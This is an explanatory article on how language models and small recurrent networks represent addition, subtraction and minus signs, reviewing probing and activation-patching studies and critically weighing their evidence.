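# How language models represent addition and subtraction, and whether the operator is stored separately from the numbers

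## What it means to store an operator separately from the numbers

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Given "7 − 3 =", it will usually produce "4", though nobody programmed it to subtract. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve the network's predictions, and any method of subtracting it learns is encoded in those weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such methods from a network's internal computations. Small sums are useful test cases because their correct answers are known.

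To answer "7 − 3 =", a network has to combine two numbers with an operator. It might represent the operator separately from the numbers, as a "minus" that is the same whether the numbers are 7 and 3 or 58 and 21. Or it might represent the minus only in combination with one or both numbers, as part of "subtract 3" or of "7 − 3" as a whole. A correct answer doesn't show which representation the network uses, since all of them can produce 4.

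### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are short strings. In "7 − 3 =", the tokens are roughly the two digits, the minus sign and the equals sign. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises every vector in a series of layers. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

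Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the token's hidden state. That is how the equals sign in "7 − 3 =" can come to hold something about the 7. The other main component of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, passes it through a nonlinear function (one that turns negative values into zero, for instance) and writes the result back. A neuron might respond, say, only to a minus together with a first number above 5. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they do several jobs, such as adding digits and subtracting them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole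 scheme as a running sum:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added since. After the last layer, the network turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and most arithmetic experiments treat the highest-scoring token as the model's answer.

Researchers mainly use two tools to study a model's internal states. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from hidden states. For example, one could collect the hidden states at "=" from a thousand problems, half with plus and half with minus, and train a probe to tell which operator each problem used. In activation patching, researchers change part of the network's internal state and observe how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation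 Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first is a clean run on one prompt ("7 + 3 =") that saves the internal states. The second uses a different prompt ("7 − 3 ="). The third repeats the second but replaces one component's state with the saved one. If the third run gives 10 instead of 4, the replaced component carried information that affects the answer. They recommend using a second prompt that differs by a token swap, as here, rather than adding random noise, because noise can put the network into states that never occur in ordinary use.

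In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) took two three-digit additions and replaced the last token's hidden state in one with the state from the other. The model never gave the other problem's sum when the state was replaced at layer 16 or earlier, but always did from layer 17 on.

### Four jobs for one minus

In 7 − 3, the minus is an operator, which specifies what to do with the two numbers. In 5 + (−3), the operator is a plus, and the minus is an operand sign, which is part of the number itself. In 3 − 7 = −4, the answer also has a result sign, which nothing in the prompt marks. The prompt 7 − 3 has the same tokens and the same operator, and its answer is positive only because the numbers are in a different order. The fourth role, the running sign, appears in longer expressions and is a number's sign after all brackets and earlier minuses are applied. In 5 − (2 − 3), the operator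 in front of the 3 is a minus, but the running sign of the 3 is plus, since the expression equals 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

People also confuse the meanings of the minus sign. In *Developing Symbol Sense for the Minus Sign*, Lamb, Bishop and colleagues say school students must learn to distinguish subtraction, negative number and "the opposite of". Only about a quarter of the middle-school students they interviewed identified −−4 as larger than −4. Proficient adults, by contrast, rewrite 3 − (x + 5) as 3 − x − 5 without pausing, treating subtraction as adding a negative number.

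The overlap complicates experiments. In problems like a + b and a − b, where neither a nor b is negative, only subtraction can give a negative result. A probe trained to detect negative results can therefore get some of its accuracy from detecting the operator.

### Why a sum of parts cannot hold the answer

Addition and subtraction both fit the formula a + s·b, where s is +1 for plus and −1 for minus. Suppose a hidden state is an additive code, meaning the sum of one part for a, one for s and one for b, with no part that depends on two of them at once. This would be enough to represent the answer if the operator never changed, because a + b and a − b are each the sum of a part for a and a part for b.

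A sum of one term that depends only on the operator and another that depends only on the numbers cannot give the right result for both addition and subtraction. The right result is a + sb, where s is +1 for addition and −1 for subtraction. If a is fixed and b increases from 0 to 1, the result goes up by 1 for addition and down by 1 for subtraction. But a sum f(s) + g(b) changes by g(1) − g(0) in both cases, and this cannot equal both +1 and −1.

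One might object that a language model does not have to produce the result as a quantity. It only has to give the right token the highest score, which is a laxer demand. It is laxer, but still too much for an additive code. Consider four problems:

4 + 1 = 5, 7 − 2 = 5, 4 + 2 = 6, 7 − 1 = 6

Suppose that each token's score is a sum of separate contributions from a, s and b. The lead of "5" over "6" is then also such a sum, and it must be positive when the answer is 5 and negative when the answer is 6. The leads in 4 + 1 and 7 − 2 must therefore add up to a positive total, and the leads in 4 + 2 and 7 − 1 to a negative one. But both totals consist of the same six contributions, from 4, 7, 1, 2, plus and minus, so no choice of contributions can satisfy both requirements.

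So some component has to make the operator and a number interact. This need not take much. Write r(x) for a neuron that passes x on when it is positive and gives 0 otherwise. For single digits,

s·b = r(b + 10s − 10) − r(b − 10s − 10)

When the operator is a plus, the first neuron outputs b and the second outputs zero, and a minus swaps these outputs. An attention head can also combine the operator with the number, because it multiplies content from one token by a weight that can depend on another. The input to the two neurons can still be a simple sum of separate parts for the operator and the number. The argument proves that the operator and the number must interact, but not where they do so or how they are represented before then.

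### Where the question becomes a real one

Whether the operator is stored separately from the numbers is a trivial question at the operator's own token. In "7 − 3", the hidden state there is just the vector for "−" before the first layer, so it contains nothing about either number. Later layers can add information about the 7, but not about the 3, because in a left-to-right model a token receives no information from the tokens after it.

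The last prompt token is "=" in every problem, so any information there about the operator or the numbers must come from earlier tokens. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced this information in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by patching the outputs of attention and MLPs between prompts with different numbers. At the last token, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from MLPs around layer 20. When they patched between problems with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the effect of those MLPs dropped sharply while that of attention barely changed. This suggests that attention delivers the operands and the MLPs produce the result. When they kept the numbers and changed the operator, the effects followed a similar path, from early MLPs at the operator's token to the same attention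 and MLP layers at the last token.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, narrowed down further where the operands come together in Llama-3-8B. They replaced each token's hidden state in roughly the first half of the layers with an average over problems with other numbers. They then let the last token take information from the other tokens for two layers, and after that only from itself and the marker that opens the text. With these restrictions, the model still solved 98.7% of the A − B problems that the full model got right, so the operands can come together late and at a single token.

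We can't yet conclude the same about the operator, because Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over problems with different numbers but the same operator. The averaged state that replaces the 3 in "7 − 3" may therefore already encode the minus sign. Both studies also excluded problems with negative answers, so neither provides evidence about how models represent the sign of the result.

### Four hypotheses

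The simplest account, the separate-operator hypothesis, is that the network represents the operator separately from both operands and combines them late, at the last prompt token. The signed-operand hypothesis is that the minus combines early with the number after it, so the last token receives a negative number such as −3, which the network can then add to the other operand. This corresponds to the rule that Lamb and colleagues find adults using, that subtracting a is the same as adding −a.

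The separate-components hypothesis holds that the operator works like a switch between two sets of heads and neurons, one that adds and one that subtracts. The last hypothesis is that there are no reusable variables, only patterns tied to particular problems. The extreme version is a lookup table of memorised answers, which *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) contrasts with step-by-step composition. The transformers it studied were not pure lookup tables, since their vectors at operator tokens correlated with intermediate results, though only at about r = 0.31. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) falls between these two hypotheses. It attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each help on a limited range of inputs, and catalogues those neurons by operation.

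| Hypothesis | Probes | Patching | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operator | One operator probe works for all numbers | The operator's part of 7 + 3, put into 9 − 2, gives 11 | Unseen pairs of numbers pose no special difficulty |
| Signed operand | 7 − 3 yields a −3 in the same form as 7 + (−3) | Minus and number move together: the −3 from 7 − 3, put into 9 + 2 in place of the 2, gives 6 | Skill at subtracting extends to adding negative numbers |
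| Separate components | A number probe trained on additions may fail on subtractions | Disabling some components ruins subtraction and spares addition | Practice at one operation does little for the other |
| No reusable variables | Probes fail on numbers absent from their training | The same replacement has different effects in different problems | Accuracy falls away from familiar problems |

More than one row can apply to the same network. In the two-neuron formula above, the operator enters as its own variable and each neuron then serves only one operation, so the separate-operator hypothesis holds at the first step and the separate-components hypothesis at the next. A network might also form a signed operand for only some expressions. Separate components for addition and subtraction could also share one code for numbers, periodic or otherwise, in which case number probes trained on addition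 would still work on subtraction.

Being able to read the operator from a model's activations is almost no evidence that the model stores it separately from the numbers. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) compared prompts that differ in a single token and found that every token it varied left a trace at the last prompt token. A probe trained on those differences identified even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence with 99 to 100% accuracy. A plus or minus should leave such a trace under any of the four hypotheses.

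### Readable, separate, used

A variable is readable if a probe can recover it from a hidden state. It is separate if one can change it there without changing anything else, and used if the model's answer depends on it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for brains and machines among states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that influence what the system does.

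Readability is the easiest of these to establish, but a network may not use what a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early probing work largely assumed that it does. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports models whose hidden states encode whether a result is positive or negative, even though their written answers often omit the minus sign. Readability also doesn't show that the network has computed anything. Shalev Merin notes that a linear probe on an additive code of two digits does no better than the same probe on the raw digits, which is the basis for formal tests that check for copied inputs.

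*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, offers a workable test of separateness. If a feature isolates one attribute, intervening on it should leave the other attributes unchanged. In 7 − 3, replacing the supposed operator should turn the minus into a plus and leave the 7 and the 3 intact. The result depends heavily on the choice of test problems. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, looked for a variable that holds the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The candidate passed when every test pair was built to switch the carry on or off, but in those pairs the tens digit of the answer changed along with the carry. The candidate failed completely on randomly chosen pairs, so it probably held the tens digit instead of the carry.

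Showing that a model uses its representation of the operator requires an intervention on that representation that changes the answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), following the philosopher Harding, adds that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. If a patch puts a plus into the state for 7 − 3 and the model answers 10, the state misrepresents the problem and the error changes the answer. An operator can meet both conditions without being stored separately from the numbers. Under the signed-operand hypothesis, for example, every subtraction depends on the minus, but no part of the state at the last prompt token represents only the minus.

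A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a network may hold the same information in several places. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied wrong plus and minus signs that models write midway through longer calculations. In all five models they tested by intervention, the choice of sign emerged mostly in the last quarter of the layers. On one calculus task, subtracting a single direction from the hidden state of Llama-3.3-70B reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs. The same operation reversed almost none in Phi-4, because about 15 of its layers write the sign redundantly.

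## Missing minus signs in model answers

The wrong signs that Agarwal and colleagues studied occur midway through long calculations. Language models also make the simpler mistake of answering 3 − 7 with 4. To get the sign right, a model has to work out which number is larger before it writes any digits, because it writes from left to right and the minus sign comes first. Some small transformers trained only on arithmetic determine the sign first and then subtract the smaller number from the larger.

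In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, a workshop paper from November 2025, Jobanputra and colleagues measured how often larger models leave out the minus sign. They tested eight pretrained models, two each from the Gemma-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families. Pretrained models have learned to continue text but have had no further training in following instructions. The tests mainly used numbers that a model reads as a single token, which are 0 to 9 for Gemma-2 and Qwen3 and 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2. The first number was larger in half of the problems and smaller in the other half. Each problem appeared in five prompt formats, from a bare equation to a worded instruction.

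Several models that could add almost perfectly did much worse at subtraction. Qwen3-8B got nearly 100% of additions right but about 57% of subtractions, and OLMo-2-32B fell from above 99% to about 56%. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B did badly at both. Nearly all the models subtracted well when the answer was positive, but five of the eight scored below 5% when it was negative.

Qwen3-8B's 57% is slightly too high for a set split evenly between positive and negative answers. The model got 4.44% of the negative answers right, so even a perfect score on the positive ones would give an average of only 52%. A score of 57% is possible if it also covers the ten problems with equal numbers, such as 4 − 4, although the researchers write that they left these out.

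Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether subtraction itself was the obstacle by rewriting each a − b as −b + a, so that 3 − 7 became −7 + 3. This changes the operator to a plus and makes the minus an operand sign, but the result stays the same. The models showed the same pattern of errors, doing well when the answer was positive and badly when it was negative. This is good evidence that the errors depend on the sign of the result and not on the operator.

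Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the models have a general difficulty producing negative integers. This conclusion is slightly broader than their two formats support, because both require the model to compare the numbers and subtract the larger from the smaller. The answer to −3 − 4 is also negative, but a model could get it by adding 3 and 4 and keeping the minus sign. Testing such problems would show whether the models struggle with the comparison or with producing a negative answer.

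The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Three of the five instructions call the operation a "difference", and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 7 is 4. The published scores are averages over all five formats, so they don't show whether the bare equation produced fewer errors. The results for −7 + 3 suggest that wording is not the whole explanation.

### Right number, missing sign?

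Jobanputra and colleagues propose that the models often compute the right magnitude and then omit the minus sign. To test this, they scored the problems with negative answers again, ignoring the sign, so both 4 and −4 counted as correct for 3 − 7. OLMo-2-32B's accuracy rose from 13.65% to 96.55%. They repeated the test with solved examples in the prompt, and with the instruction-tuned version of each model. The table gives the accuracy on problems with negative answers, in percent.

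| Model | No examples | No examples, sign ignored | Five examples | Five examples, sign ignored | Instruction-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.33 | 24.89 | 0.00 | 95.56 | 100.00 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.67 | 33.78 | 0.00 | 92.00 | 100.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.13 | 33.51 | 31.46 | 87.72 | 91.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.22 | 49.11 | 1.52 | 90.71 | 99.91 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.70 | 95.55 | 18.97 | 99.09 | 99.54 |
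| OLMo-2-32B | 13.65 | 96.55 | 5.09 | 94.51 | 88.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.44 | 36.89 | 4.89 | 96.44 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.44 | 72.44 | 55.11 | 90.67 | 100.00 |

Without examples, the proposal fits the two OLMo-2 models very well and most of the others poorly. Five of the eight models got less than 50% of the answers right even when the sign was ignored. Gemma-2-9B scored 24.89%, barely above the 20% it would get by always writing "1", since 9 of the 45 possible pairs differ by 1. Qwen3-8B almost always solved problems like 7 − 3, but on problems like 3 − 7 it gave the right digit, with or without a minus sign, only 37% of the time. If it had done the same subtraction and dropped the sign, that figure would be close to 100%. Even Qwen3-14B, the best of the eight, got the number wrong on about 28% of the problems and only the sign wrong on 8%.

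The proposal fits much better when the prompt includes five solved examples. All eight models then scored at least 87% when the sign was ignored, but only Qwen3-14B scored above 32% when the sign had to be correct. The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B with ten examples, which gave the right digit 99.56% of the time but never gave the correct negative answer.

Examples therefore taught the models to produce the right magnitude but not the sign. Jobanputra and colleagues describe the benefit for the complete answer as modest and inconsistent, which overstates it, since with five examples four models improved and four got worse. Qwen3-14B fell from 64.44% to 55.11%, and then to 15.11% with ten examples. One possible reason is that the examples had positive answers and so showed the models a pattern of replying with a bare number, but the paper doesn't specify the signs.

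A correct magnitude doesn't show that the model did the subtraction properly up to the last step, because a network that ignored the order of the two numbers would also output 4 for both 7 − 3 and 3 − 7. Researchers have to examine the models' internals to find out whether they retain any information about the order.

### What the sign probe measures

Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final-layer hidden states of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict whether the result of a subtraction should be positive or negative. Over five runs on single-token numbers, the probes averaged 100% accuracy for Gemma-2 and Qwen3 and 99.66% for Llama. On numbers of up to three tokens, they averaged between 99.10% and 99.94%. The researchers conclude that the models represent the sign internally but fail to transfer it to the written answer.

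The 100% scores are less impressive than they look. With single digits and no equal pairs, there are only 90 distinct problems, which the five prompt formats turn into 450 prompts. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers split these between training and testing. If they did it at random, almost every test prompt would have the same two numbers as some training prompt, and the probe could succeed by memorising pairs. Memorisation is much less likely with the longer numbers, which have far more possible pairs, so the high accuracy probably does reflect something general about the hidden states.

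It is harder to tell what the probe detects, because it could classify every problem correctly even if the network had never compared the two numbers. The probe's label depends only on whether a is smaller than b. If the hidden state contains only a copy of each number, in a form that a linear probe can read, the probe can weight a positively and b negatively, add the results and check whether the total is below zero. An additive code cannot hold the answers to both additions and subtractions, but it is sufficient here because every problem is a subtraction.

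*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that linear probes can recover numerical values from the hidden states of several language models. Its subtraction experiments used only problems with positive answers, so they provide no evidence about how models represent the sign of a result.

Including a few addition problems would have made the probe more informative. In 3 + 7, the first number is smaller but the result is positive. A probe that detects the sign of the result should classify this problem as positive, while one that has learned "the first number is smaller" would classify it as negative. Even then, the probe would not identify the operator, because 7 − 3 and 7 + 3 both have positive results and a state that represents only the result's sign cannot distinguish them.

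The gap between the probe and the answers could also arise if the sign does reach the output but is too weak to change what the model writes. Apart from a rescaling step, the minus token's score is a linear function of the final hidden state, so it is itself something like a probe. If this score were higher in every problem with a negative answer than in any other problem, but always lower than the top digit's score, a trained probe could reach 100% while the model never wrote a minus. Comparing the minus token's scores across problems would test this, but Jobanputra and colleagues report only the answers the models wrote.

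They also didn't intervene on the hidden states. A convincing intervention would change the answer to 3 − 7 from 4 to −4 and leave the digit alone. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a similar standard to another hidden variable, the carried 1 in column arithmetic. The researchers chose problems in which changing the incoming carry should alter only one digit of the answer. After failing to control the carry by steering with probes, they patched activations between 64 pairs of problems and never obtained the complete answer that the changed carry should have produced. They note that they may have intervened in the wrong places, or that the model may not represent a carry in the form they assumed.

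### A similar gap in comparing numbers

A model that leaves out the minus sign may be unable to compare the numbers, or it may compare them but not use the result. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied comparison alone. They asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Given one solved example, the models answered correctly between 50% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the question identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. Unlike the sign probe, these probes had a documented test set, which contained 1,600 problems separate from the 8,000 used for training.

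The gap appeared only when the two numbers were in different notations. The models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. An inability to tell that 7 is larger than 3 is therefore unlikely to be why pretrained models omit the minus sign from the answer to 3 − 7, although a direct question about size may prompt a comparison that a subtraction problem doesn't.

Yuchi and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether a probe reads a comparison the model has already made or makes the comparison itself. They first trained probes to estimate the size of each number, then compared the two estimates. This worked poorly when one number was less than twice the other, and no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other. They then trained a probe to read the comparison directly from the last prompt token. In four of the seven models, this second probe was much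 more accurate on close pairs. A probe that subtracted two noisy estimates should have failed on those pairs, so these four models probably compare the numbers internally. A similar result for a − b, with large numbers that are close together, would strengthen the case that models work out the sign of the result.

Their models' mistakes also show how strongly an example can influence the form of an answer. When comparing two numbers, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the solved example, Llama-2-7B switched to always choosing the first, because it was copying the position of the correct answer in the example. If an example can influence which number a model chooses, a few examples with positive answers could well lead a model to omit a minus sign.

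Fine-tuning the seven models on these questions narrowed the gap, raising their average accuracy from 57.33% to 91.61%. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the comparison probe and the model together, so that the hidden states also had to support the probe, the average reached 94.83%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. They caution that none of this shows how a model uses the comparison when it answers, because they never altered the hidden states directly.

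### Instruction tuning and newer models

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, largely corrected the missing minus signs. The tuned versions of the eight models in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* scored between 88.27% and 100% on negative answers. Llama-3-70B rose from 0.22% to 99.91%. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that the models improved because they were trained on similar problems during tuning. They examined the data used to tune OLMo-2 and found collections of math problems that include subtractions in which the first number is smaller than the second.

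However, the comparison is not fair, because the pretrained models could write at most 20 tokens, while the tuned ones could write up to 500. That is enough to note that the second number is larger, so the answer must be negative, and then copy the sign from that note. The tuned models also used their own default instructions and sampling settings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from written working rather than from a change in how the network computes a sign. Limiting both versions to a bare answer would separate these two explanations.

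Agarwal and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with one model, Qwen-2.5-72B. They ran its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions on the same 49 short arithmetic texts and measured how much each late MLP directly raised the score of a minus sign relative to a plus sign. In the pretrained version, the MLP in layer 78 raised it by an average of 3.44 points where the text had a minus and 1.23 where it had a plus. After tuning, these averages were 4.82 and 1.99. The MLP was therefore already biased towards minus signs in general before instruction tuning, and tuning increased the bias.

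This can be consistent with the finding that pretrained models leave minus signs out, because the two experiments offer the model different choices. Agarwal and colleagues compared a minus with a plus, whereas a model that answers 3 − 7 normally chooses between a minus and a digit. They suggest that the preference for minus comes from ordinary mathematical writing, which marks negative results with a minus and leaves positive ones unmarked, but they haven't measured this in any training data. A stronger general preference for minus could help a model write a minus instead of a digit when it represents the result's sign only weakly. This preference could not by itself explain the tuned models' accuracy, since they also have to avoid writing a minus when the answer is positive.

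Newer tuned models rarely get the sign of a plain subtraction wrong. Agarwal and colleagues gave 48 problems such as 476 − 675 to five models, including Gemma-3-27B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, and 237 of the 240 answers had the correct sign. All three errors came from Gemma. The instructions asked for an explicit plus or minus and for all the steps, so the models could not omit the sign by default and could work through the problem before answering. In four of the five models, the chosen sign's lead over the other peaked in the last quarter of the layers on every problem, usually in the last layer. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 5 in about half the problems. Since the models had already written out their steps, these measurements may show where a model copies a sign rather than where it works one out.

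Harder calculations still produce sign errors, mostly in weaker models. Agarwal and colleagues describe a benchmark of 660 linear-algebra problems on which ten models made a total of 270 sign errors. The four weakest models made 221 of these, and Gemini-3.1-Pro made none.

In determinant calculations, subtracting the direction that Agarwal and colleagues used to reverse Llama-3.3-70B's wrong minus signs also reversed 131 of 138 correct ones. It left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. Across the five models, a random direction of the same size reversed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. Agarwal's direction therefore affects whether Llama writes a minus, even where a minus is correct. However, the signs in these calculations are operators in the model's own working, and the researchers didn't repeat the intervention on the signs of answers to plain subtractions.

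## Probing recurrent networks for the running sign

A subtraction such as 3 − 7 has only one operator, but in a longer expression with brackets, a network also has to work out each number's running sign. Researchers first looked for this sign in small networks that predate today's language models. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained such networks on bracketed additions and subtractions, then used probes to test which of two procedures the networks followed.

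Most of their analysis concerns a gated recurrent unit (GRU). Like other recurrent networks, it reads an expression one token at a time and updates a single hidden state after each one. Here the state was a vector of only 15 numbers. Unlike a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens, a recurrent network has only its current state and the next token to work with.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs on expressions of one, two, four, five and seven numbers, giving them only the correct final answers as targets. The expressions used whole numbers from −10 to 10, with brackets around every operation. Most of the GRUs also handled expressions of three, six, eight and nine numbers, which were left out of training. Their errors grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

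### Two procedures for one expression

The expression "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)" equals −1. The recursive procedure evaluates each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it saves the result so far and the operator before the bracket, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and combines them with the bracket's value. After "three", it holds 2 − 3 = −1 and has not yet used the 5.

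The cumulative procedure keeps one total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. This requires tracking the running sign, which Hupkes and colleagues call the mode. A minus flips the running sign and a plus leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves a copy of the current sign, and the matching closing bracket restores it. In 5 − (2 − 3), for example, the total after "three" is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

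| Token | Recursive: result | Recursive: saved | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: running sign | Cumulative: saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | | 5 | + | |
| − | 5 | | 5 | − | |
| ( ( | 0 | 5 −, 0 + | 5 | − | −, − |
| 2 | 2 | 5 −, 0 + | 3 | − | −, − |
| − | 2 | 5 −, 0 + | 3 | + | −, − |
| 3 | −1 | 5 −, 0 + | 6 | + | −, − |
| ) | −1 | 5 − | 6 | − | − |
| + | −1 | 5 − | 6 | − | − |
| 7 | 6 | 5 − | −1 | − | − |
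| ) | −1 | | −1 | − | |

Both procedures have to store earlier operators, but only the recursive one also has to store earlier results. At every point, the cumulative total is also a sensible guess at the final answer, because numbers drawn evenly from −10 to 10 average zero.

### Probe results for the GRU

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of their best GRU. The probe for the running sign was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% accurate on expressions of nine. They compared the probes' predictions, token by token, with the values that the cumulative and recursive procedures should produce. Over 5,000 nine-number expressions, the correlation was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive result. They conclude that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative procedure. The fit isn't exact, because the predicted total drifts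 at every token, while the true total changes only when the network reads a number.

The low correlation for the recursive procedure is weaker evidence than the high correlation for the cumulative procedure because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a probe can also fail when it is too simple to extract information that is present.

The reported accuracy of 98% or more for the running sign suggests that the GRU itself combines the operators, at least in short expressions. A linear probe could read a single operator from a copy of it, but it can't compute the running sign from separate copies of two or more operators, because a second minus turns the sign back to plus. If the brackets fall at random, the running sign depends on two or more operators at more than a quarter of the tokens in a five-number expression. A linear probe with only separate copies would get at least a quarter of those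 tokens wrong, so it could reach about 93% at most.

The GRU seems to track the running sign less reliably when many operators combine. The probes for the cumulative procedure did very well on left-branching expressions, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), and badly on right-branching ones, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))). The GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions. These poor results surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because all the brackets in a right-branching expression close at the end, so the cumulative procedure never needs a saved sign.

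One possible explanation is that left-branching expressions barely test the running sign. Every number after the first directly follows its own operator, so a network that ignored the brackets and applied the latest operator would always be right. In a right-branching expression, the running sign depends on whether the number of minuses so far is even or odd, so missing one minus reverses the sign of everything that follows.

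### An operator in two dimensions

Hupkes and colleagues also trained tree-shaped networks, which receive the bracket structure ready-made. To process 5 − (2 + 3), such a network first combines the vectors for 2, plus and 3 into a new vector, then combines that vector with those for 5 and minus. It never needs a running sign, because it finishes each bracket before using the result. The vectors have only two coordinates, so the researchers could plot the whole computation. Each combination follows the same formula:

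output = tanh(L·left + M·operator + R·right + bias)

L, M and R are learned matrices, and tanh leaves small values almost unchanged and flattens large ones to nearly 1 or −1. Everything inside the brackets is an additive code, with one part for each number and one for the operator. These parts interact only through tanh.

In the trained network, M turns plus and minus into roughly opposite vectors, while L and R place the left and right numbers on nearly perpendicular lines. A simplified version with made-up weights shows how this can produce both operations. Let k be a small constant and c a large one, and suppose the numbers a and b together with the bias contribute

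(k(a − b) + c, k(a + b) + c)

If a plus adds (c, −c) and a minus adds (−c, c), the sums are

plus: (k(a − b) + 2c, k(a + b))
minus: (k(a − b), k(a + b) + 2c)

The tanh function then pushes the coordinate containing 2c to about 1 and leaves the other nearly unchanged. That other coordinate holds the sum after a plus and the difference after a minus. In the trained network, the results of additions likewise lie on a vertical line and those of subtractions on a horizontal one. At the next step, L and R project both lines onto the same scale, so the network can use a result the same way whichever operation produced it.

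The operator clearly has its own code here, and one can trace exactly how the network uses it. However, the design guarantees much of this separation, because the operator enters as its own vector with its own matrix. Training also did not always succeed. Of eight tree networks trained to tell which of two expressions was larger, six reached 98% to 99% accuracy and two did no better than chance.

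### Why readability does not show use

Hupkes and colleagues write that high probe accuracy indicates that a network computes the probed information. They don't test whether the GRU uses that information. In two of the 15 units, activity changed sharply whenever the running sign changed, but they say it is hard to tell whether the network computes the sign in those units.

A recurrent network that answers correctly must use some information about the running sign. After both "5 − (" and "5 + (", the total is 5. If the hidden states were identical, the network would give the same answer once it had read "2 + 3)", though the correct answers are 0 and 10. But a probe may read a pattern that the network doesn't use, because the hidden state might encode the sign in two ways, only one of which affects the answer.

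Networks can retain information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe then identified the tense of new sentences with up to 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model trained on mixed tenses gave 82.9%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to between 61% and 63% when the vectors started out random.

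In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of their training strings at random. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less irrelevant information, which slightly strengthens the probing evidence from the 15-number GRU.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They removed a property from the final hidden states of BERT, an early transformer language model, and measured whether it became worse at predicting words. Probes could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%. Removing this information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% for phrase beginnings and 94.3% for phrase ends. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun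 or verb, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it affected word prediction. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the layer they changed.

Their removal method was crude, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) later showed. Removing grammatical relations with it lowered BERT's accuracy to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%. A more precise method lowered it only to 79.5%, and its random equivalent did almost no damage. The original method therefore exaggerated how much some properties matter. The 2025 paper didn't retest phrase boundaries, but that result is less vulnerable, because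 a method that removes too much should lower accuracy even when the property doesn't matter, and removing phrase boundaries caused no drop at all.

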